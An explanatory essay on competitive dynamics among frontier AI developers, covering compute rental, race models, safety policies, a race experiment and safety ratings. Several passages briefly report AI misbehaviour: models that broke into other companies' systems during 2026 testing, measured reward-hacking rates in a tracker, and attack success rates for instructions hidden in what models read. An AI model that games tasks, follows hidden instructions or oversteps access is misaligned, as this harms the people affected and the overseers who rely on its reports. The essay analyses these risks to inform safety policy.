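Leaving the chips idle is almost never the best choice. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run all 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 for a month costs about $18 million, or 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's monthly rent. Even if rents fell by 90 per cent, the owner would do better to keep the machines on. Waiting for a better price is risky because the chips lose value as newer ones come out. Tenants are also not in short supply now. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, does not expect to be able to meet demand this year or next.

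The highest bidders are likely to be the companies with the most customers per chip, currently the leaders. Both of SpaceX's big tenants develop frontier models. When a follower rents compute to a leader, the gap between them widens because the leader gains what the follower gives up. For example, if the leader has 70 units of compute and the follower rents it 20 of its own 30, the leader's advantage grows from 2.3:1 to 9:1 without any new chips being built.

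The real change at xAI was smaller, since it couldn't train well on Colossus 1 anyway. Anthropic didn't take the site mainly for training either. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold, and it had been rationing Claude at busy times, so it used the new chips to raise customers' limits. Chips that serve customers can still help research indirectly, by freeing other chips for experiments and by bringing in subscriptions that help pay for the next model. If most of the capacity went to customers Anthropic would otherwise have turned away, the extra subscriptions probably mattered more than the freed chips.

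Musk has described the Anthropic deal as short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back. It could do that fairly easily after the first six months. SpaceX has promised chips to Google until the middle of 2029, by which time those chips will be far less useful for catching up.

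## Do developers behind the frontier have less reason to slow down?

Most trailing developers, SpaceX included, are still training new models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. A trailing developer could answer that slowing down is the leaders' job. The argument has three steps:

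1. New danger comes from capabilities that nobody has yet learned to handle.
2. A follower reproduces capabilities that already exist.
3. Its progress therefore adds little danger until it draws level with the leader.

In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a follower builds an equally capable model eight months later, software companies will have had those eight months to look for the flaws and fix them.

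Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader that slowed down would therefore slow its followers too, but a follower would have much less effect on the leader by slowing down.

The argument that followers have less reason to slow down is only about speed, so they still have to test and guard their models. It is convincing for a developer that is far behind, keeps its models closed and copies the leaders' safeguards as well as their methods. Many of the followers closest to the frontier don't meet all of these conditions. For example, the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' parameters.

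### A model in which only the leader creates risk

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the argument as a game between two profit-seeking firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, grows from a starting level at the chosen speed, so a firm that races for one period gains one unit. The safety threshold, X, is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

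The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

Disaster can occur only if D is positive. Its hazard, or rate per period, then stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The hazard depends only on the higher of the two capabilities, so a follower can advance as fast as it likes without changing the hazard, as long as it stays behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume this, so their results aren't evidence that followers are harmless. Their model is useful for working out how firms would behave if followers were harmless.

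Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

and firm 2's formula is the mirror image. A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the paper's "pacing strategy", a firm that is behind always races. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until either the follower or the safety threshold catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves forward with it at speed g. Two firms that are level also move with the threshold once they are on it, and they pause if they are moderately above it. If they are very far above it, they both race because they would lose too much by waiting.

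A developer behind the frontier races because it profits without adding any risk. It also races because a leader is more willing to slow down for a follower that will soon catch up.

### Low, middle and high hazard

Whether the firms would follow this strategy depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the real, changing one. The table shows which strategies are stable, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The numbers use values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), which are not estimates of the real AI industry.

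| Effective hazard | General condition | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Middle | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| High | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff equals the extra profit growth both firms get if they race instead of pacing. When the hazard is below this cutoff, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff equals the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. When the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for at least a while, even if its rival never will.

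In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each would race against a rival that always races, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and when the firms are more patient.

The model does not directly include chips. In it, both firms have the same top speed, so a follower can always catch a leader that has paused. This is a reasonable description of Meta but a much worse one of Mistral, which may not have enough compute to reach the leader's level during a short pause.

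### Two cases with the leader paused

Suppose the leader has paused at capability 10, while the safety threshold is at 9 and rises by 0.5 per period. The threshold will reach the leader's capability after two periods.

A follower that starts at 7 and races at full speed would take three periods to reach 10. The safety threshold reaches 10 sooner, and the leader then starts advancing again at 0.5 per period. The follower therefore needs four periods to catch up, at capability 11. The threshold has also reached 11 by then, so the follower has raced the whole way without ever being above it.

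A follower that starts at 9.5 draws level with the leader after half a period. Safety has only reached 9.25 by then, so both firms are 0.75 above it. Under the pacing strategy, the follower also pauses for the next one and a half periods, until safety reaches 10. If it keeps racing instead, it becomes the new frontier and reaches 11.5 in that time.

As a rough estimate, if the hazard is 0.1 × D per period, the chance of disaster over the two periods is about 9.5 per cent in both cases, provided that the nearer follower stops when it reaches 10. If it keeps advancing, the chance doubles to about 19 per cent, and the danger is still growing when the two periods end. In this model, a follower has no safety reason to slow down until it draws level, when it gains a strong one.

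### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' safety policies use similar reasoning. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when others already offer comparably dangerous systems. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on models that could cause severe harm. When it announced the framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

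OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, citing Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. One weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased.

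The framework's wording may change. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI was still assessing Astra under the version it announced in April 2025.

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released something dangerous with weaker protection, so a developer can't invoke it merely for being behind. But a follower with a similar clause could use it more often than a leader, because it would have more rivals with comparable systems.

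### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and PC Gamer reported that it no longer included the core commitment to pause.

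Anthropic's newer policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, makes delays depend on competitors and sets out three situations. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

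| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
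| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If Anthropic is in the lead, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. It also contains no promise to delay if a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, the situation in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

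Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

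The new policy does limit the use of arguments about marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and say so when a model is dangerous in absolute terms. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse, but they don't require a pause.

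It is unclear whether the promise to delay applies now. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model hadn't met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That would be hard to show, since Meta was two points behind Anthropic on a general index in October. The policy therefore requires less of Anthropic as its competitors catch up.

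Anthropic has slowed down anyway, pausing general releases of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had forced it. The policy allows this, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate.

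Anthropic's case for staying near the front depends on how much influence it would lose by falling back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's comment "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei takes a softer position in his November essay, arguing that a leading company can pull others towards good practices more strongly, but that a company behind can still do so to some extent. If he is right, a company in second place has less reason to fear losing influence by pausing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

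### Disasters a follower can cause alone

In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, firms share one risk, set by whichever firm is more capable. Real developers each train their own models and run their own tests, so each can have its own accident. Some leading developers' models broke into other companies' systems during testing in 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. A follower could misconfigure a test just as easily, even if a leader had already built an equally capable model without trouble.

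Now suppose, in the same two cases, that each firm above the safety threshold adds a hazard of 0.1 times its own distance above the threshold. The follower that starts at 7 still adds nothing, because it never crosses the threshold. But if the follower that starts at 9.5 races to 10 and then pauses, the chance of disaster over the two periods rises from about 9.5 per cent to 17 per cent. If it pauses at 9.5 straight away, the chance is about 12 per cent.

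If each developer's risks are separate, a follower should start to worry when it reaches the safety threshold, which may be well before it catches up with the leader. A developer far behind could still race. Followers can also learn from the leaders' accidents, but only if the leaders publish enough detail and the followers change their own procedures.

### Weaker safeguards

The model also gives both firms the same safety threshold, although safety research protects only the developers that use it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and can safely handle 9, while the follower has a capability of 9.5 and can safely handle only 7.5. The follower then exceeds its safe level by two units and the leader by one. In general, a follower exceeds its safe level by more than the leader does whenever it is further behind on safety than on capability.

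Safeguards can use up scarce compute too. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. That would set a developer back about a month if it applied to all of its work, by IFP's rough conversion from compute to time. A company seven months behind wouldn't gain much by skipping the monitoring, though it might be tempted to if falling behind makes people take more risks.

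Followers can copy safeguards as well as capabilities. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. That should make safeguards cheaper for a follower than they were for the leader, but the follower still has to want to adopt them, and customers who immediately notice a more capable model may never notice better monitoring.

A follower with weak safeguards can also affect the leaders without overtaking them. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause would allow it to relax its own requirements after a dangerous release by a less careful rival, provided that OpenAI counts the rival as a frontier developer. The clause's conditions limit the damage, but when a developer's safety policy depends on what its rivals do, followers can influence risk in a way that they can't in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

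### Open weights

A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot couldn't withdraw Kimi K3, because other people already have copies of its parameters. Those people could also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, even if Moonshot later paused.

Followers can increase the danger of misuse even when they only reproduce existing capabilities, because that danger depends on how many people can use a capability as well as on whether it exists. Leaders sometimes sell their most dangerous models only to selected customers. If a follower publishes a comparable model six to eight months later, it will be the first to give that capability to everyone.

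The usual reply is that the delay gives defenders time to prepare, often with help from the leaders' models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests, which is fairly reassuring. But defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get it to users, and GLM-5.3 reportedly produced its Firefox attacks before the fixes had reached users. An open-weight follower whose model has that ability has good reason to hold back its release, even if a closed model could do the same months earlier.

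### The leader's room to pause

A follower can also make it harder for the leader to pause. If the leader is D above the safety threshold, it has to wait D/g periods for safety to catch up. A follower racing at full speed gains one unit per period, so the leader can wait that long and stay in front only if its lead is at least D/g. In the two cases above, the leader needs a lead of two units, which it has over the follower at 7 but not over the one at 9.5.

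Each unit the follower gains removes a period in which the leader could have paused alone. Anthropic's policy has the same problem, because a follower can end the company's duty to delay by closing the gap, even if it never takes the lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the leader can let the follower catch up, after which both firms pace together. A smaller lead can make slowing down more attractive, because the leader has less to lose. With the earlier discount rate of 3 and effective hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety threshold does better by slowing down at once than by racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29 units. This assumes that the follower will pace once the two are level.

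The result depends on that assumption. For a leader that is 0.1 units ahead, racing immediately is worth 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. Slowing down now is worth 0.370 times that rate if the follower will pace after catching up, but only 0.340 times if the follower will keep racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it thinks the follower will do later, even though the follower adds no danger before it catches up.

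The leader must also be able to see what the follower is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see a firm's internal progress, during which the firm can race in secret. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, pacing fails if the delay is longer than about 0.6 periods. By then a secret racer would be 0.3 units ahead. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could shorten the delay, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Followers near the frontier would need them too, because a follower could catch up internally months before releasing anything.

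## Does falling behind make developers take more risks?

The claim that followers add little danger assumes that they are about as careful as the leaders. A developer that is behind may be tempted to skip safety work to catch up. Researchers who have modelled this temptation disagree about when it is strongest, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a follower can still win. The only evidence on actual behaviour is one online experiment with small stakes and some ratings in which followers mostly score worse on safety, though the ratings don't show why.

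### Capability, precautions and the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

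A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two. The follower gains by undercutting the leader only while a win at its own level of precaution is worth more than letting the leader win. It therefore won't go below (1 − e) times the leader's level. The leader takes as much precaution as it can without losing to a follower at that floor, which gives

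s(leader) = Δ / e

s(follower) = (1 − e) × Δ / e

until the leader reaches complete precaution. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later worked out the follower's formula.

With e at 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes 20 per cent of full precautions and the follower takes 10 per cent. If the gap widens to 0.25, they take 50 and 25 per cent. The follower is less careful than the leader in both cases, but both are more careful when the gap is wider. The leader always wins here, so the follower's carelessness matters only because it forces the leader to cut precautions too. On these assumptions, a follower does more harm by catching up than by falling further behind.

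The number of teams also matters. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can outweigh everything a team gains by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
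| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the top two are more likely to be close together. However, extra teams can lower the risk when capabilities vary a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that has cut corners is then less likely to win. All these percentages depend on invented inputs, so only their direction matters.

### When a follower gambles

A team that is clearly behind cannot win in that model, because the highest score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology before they understand it properly. In this model, a state that is behind may still win by deploying early. It cuts corners on safety if it is very hostile to the leader and fairly close in capability. If it is less hostile or much weaker, it holds back until it has caught up.

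A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs it e, and a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. The gamble is worthwhile when

e > d / (w + d)

With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the follower gambles if losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. A weaker follower, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, gambles only if losing is more than two-thirds as bad as a disaster.

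When a hostile and capable follower catches up, the shared risk falls because the follower no longer needs to gamble on a version of the technology that it barely understands. This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result.

Neither model closely matches the AI industry, which has no agreed finish line. A company with the second-best AI system can still sell it, so losing is probably far less bad for Meta than a disaster would be. The gambling case better fits two governments that expect AI to decide a military rivalry, and perhaps a start-up about to run out of money.

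Stafford and colleagues also warn about risk compensation, where people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. If competitors have been avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, a partial safety fix may lead them to deploy it. Sharing safety research with followers could therefore increase risk in some cases, though it should help if they were going to deploy that version anyway.

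### Knowing a rival's position

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the basic structure of *Racing to the Precipice* but let luck affect who wins. If k is a state's capability minus its precautions, state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

where m is decisiveness, or how reliably a better performance leads to victory. A lead of 0.1 gives state 1 a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 95 per cent when m is 30. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because each precaution a state drops buys a bigger increase in its chance of winning.

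When each state knows only its own capability, the weakest states cut precautions the most, since they are probably behind. When states also learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions drastically. In one of the paper's examples, this extra knowledge makes the race safer if the parameter m is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6.

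The paper's historical example of a competitor that wrongly thought it was behind is the United States in the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a country can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind, but missile counts are poor evidence of whether anyone skipped safety work.

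AI developers know roughly where they stand from public tests, though the leaders keep some of their best models unreleased. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, which fairly describes followers that copy proven methods. If so, more openness could make a close race worse. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can coordinate their pace only if they can see each other's progress. Firms in that model can respond to each other over time, whereas the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their precautions once. Real developers choose repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion.

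In the model so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where each developer could have its own accident, so the loser's precautions count too. Both developers then take fewer precautions, because neither controls the overall risk. If both developers' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, precautions fall by 45 per cent, provided they weren't already at the maximum.

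### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a simple race in which each played a company competing against one other company. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more than Safe in each round, whatever the opponent did.

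Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting data. They had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often, at 64 per cent.

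The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move has a 10 per cent chance of causing a setback, and the player ends with about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both play Safe throughout. At a maximum of 60 per cent, the average is 103.

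The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an opponent's Unsafe choice made a player more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This effect multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) by 1.83, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race.

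The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by 26 per cent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This estimate adjusts for each player's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the reduction is 21 per cent and is not statistically significant (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

The direction of the effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table adds up the coefficients from the version with the significant result. The paper doesn't report significance tests for the last three rows.

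| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated one average effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, neither the opponent's choice (p = 0.057) nor race position (p = 0.064) was significant at the 5 per cent level. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The finding that players respond to a rival's risk-taking is better supported, but it is still an association from an exploratory analysis.

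The design also gives players who are behind a reason to choose Unsafe that real developers don't have. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra points from Unsafe without any risk, whereas a real AI developer can cause an accident even while behind.

The stakes were small too, with bonuses capped at £5, and the players were individuals without colleagues, customers or regulators. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and bystanders. People might be more careful when others could get hurt, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm, and the experiment can't show which.

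### Published safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades real developers on 37 indicators. Its panel of seven experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards, in which developers describe an AI model and how they tested it. One panel member, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models above, and the institute helped fund Han's work on the experiment.

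| Developer | Position in mid-2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Leader | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Leader | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Follower | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Follower | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Follower | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Follower | D | F | 0.65 |
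| DeepSeek | Follower | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Follower | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The three leaders average 2.3 and the six followers 0.8. Some of the differences are basic. Anthropic had solid tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. xAI had published no results on AI research ability and had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. Even the leaders scored no higher than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe.

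Being behind doesn't fully explain these grades. xAI was closer to the frontier than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud but scored lower than both. The Future of Life Institute says the Chinese developers' ratings largely reflect their country's regulatory environment. It criticises Mistral's executives for playing down or dismissing extreme risks. The leaders also have more money than most followers, so they may be able to afford more safety staff.

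Disclosure also raises a developer's score on the index, so a developer that takes precautions without disclosing them gets less credit. Only five companies answered the institute's survey, and they have the five highest scores. Answering counts towards the grade and gives the panel more evidence.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok,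 at 62.8 per cent.

Google's Gemini 4 models did best on another test, which hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts in no more than 2.5 per cent of cases, compared with 94.3 per cent for one of Nvidia's open models. Google's position as a company can't explain why its models did best on this test but came near the bottom of the other.

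Changes within a company are more informative than comparisons between companies, because a company's nationality and ownership mostly stay the same. Meta's grade rose while it was catching up, and xAI's fell as it began renting chips to its rivals. We would expect both changes if being behind makes developers less careful. However, OpenAI's grade also fell while it was still a leader, and the institute reports that all three leaders and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Some made those promises depend on what competitors do, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that leaders cut precautions as followers get closer.

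Meta had also rebuilt its AI division, and xAI had lost many of its senior researchers. Either change could have affected safety work directly. Meta didn't reach the frontier until October, four months after the panel stopped collecting evidence, so these grades can't show whether it became more careful once it got there.

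## Does cheaper computing make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

Developers buy much of their capability, so the price of compute affects how hard they race and how much they can spend on safety. Most of the models discussed so far treat capability as given or let developers choose how fast it grows, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include the price of compute in a race model. They find that cheaper compute makes the race safer if safety keeps up with performance as developers buy more compute, and more dangerous if it doesn't. Nobody has measured whether safety keeps up with performance in this way for AI.

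### What each developer buys

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Its performance is

p = B × Xp^β

where B is the developer's productivity and β is how well performance scales. With β at 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Its safety is

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where A and α do the same jobs for safety work. The number s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the chance is s / (1 + s), or 90 per cent.

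The last parameter, θ, is the safety-performance trade-off. It measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it gets more capable. At θ = 1, a 1 per cent rise in performance cuts the odds of safety by about 1 per cent, unless the developer spends more on safety. At θ = 0, performance makes no difference to safety. A negative θ means better systems are easier to keep safe. That might happen in markets where only safe products sell, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

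A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so with two developers

q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

and a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer a further amount, d. Everyone also pays for the compute they bought.

A developer bears the whole expense of its own safety measures but shares the benefit with the other developers. Jensen gives an example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on the model. Two developers each earn 1 if both are careful. Either can triple its own payoff by taking a risk that has a 50 per cent chance of leaving both with nothing. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its rival 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75. Each developer can therefore expect more by taking the risk,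 whatever the other does, but if both take it, each can expect less than if neither had.

### Whose accidents count

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. If two developers are each 90 per cent safe, that chance is 81 per cent, and adding a third equally safe developer lowers it to 73 per cent.

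In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The overall chance of avoiding one is then the average of the developers' separate chances, weighted by how likely each is to win. If three developers are each 90 per cent safe, the overall chance is still 90 per cent.

The winner-only rule, which counts only the risk from the developer that wins the race, fits a danger that arises only when somebody builds the first system powerful enough to escape human control. For accidents like the break-ins of 2026, it makes more sense to treat each developer's risk as independent. The choice between these assumptions greatly affects which developers to subsidise.

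### When cheaper compute helps

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of safety by c^α. Its performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies the odds by c^(−θβ). Together, the odds change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

When α and β are both 0.5 and the starting odds of safety are 9 to 1, the effect of doubling compute depends on θ. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, so the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1 and the chance of safety rises from 90 to about 91.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance falls to about 88.3 per cent. To keep it at 90 per cent in the second case, a developer that doubled its performance compute would need about 2.8 times its original safety compute.

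This calculation holds the division of spending fixed, but developers can change that division when the price falls. Jensen and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. They find that, for identical developers and under both rules for combining risk, a lower price makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

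The table gives the solutions to their equations for two identical developers with independent risks when the price of compute halves. It assumes that a developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster (d = 0), and that each developer starts out 90 per cent safe.

| Trade-off (θ) | Each developer's safety with twice the compute, same division | Each developer's safety after both choose again | Share of compute spent on safety |
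|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 91.0% | Falls from 18% to 16% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | Stays at 20% |
| 1.5 | 88.3% | 89.1% | Rises from 22% to 24% |

The developers' choices reduce the effect in both directions but don't reverse it. Developers put a larger share of their compute into racing when safety gets easier and a smaller share when it gets harder.

### A subsidy big enough to end the race

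A government or cloud company might instead give one developer a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount brings the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, provided that d is above zero. The rivals can barely compete, and the favoured developer has plenty of cheap compute left for safety.

Smaller discounts can make the race more dangerous, unless θ is low. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen says that a small advantage for one developer can be especially bad, because those behind may trade safety for performance to try to catch up.

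Jensen and colleagues also admit that the result strictly holds only if the prize is fixed, so that better performance is valuable only because it helps a developer win. AI companies earn more from better models even without a close rival, so a heavily subsidised leader might well keep pursuing performance. The model counts only disasters and leaves out what an unrivalled developer might do with its power.

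In any case, no government behind the frontier could afford this. Leicht's $500 billion would at best bring a coalition roughly level with the leaders for a while.

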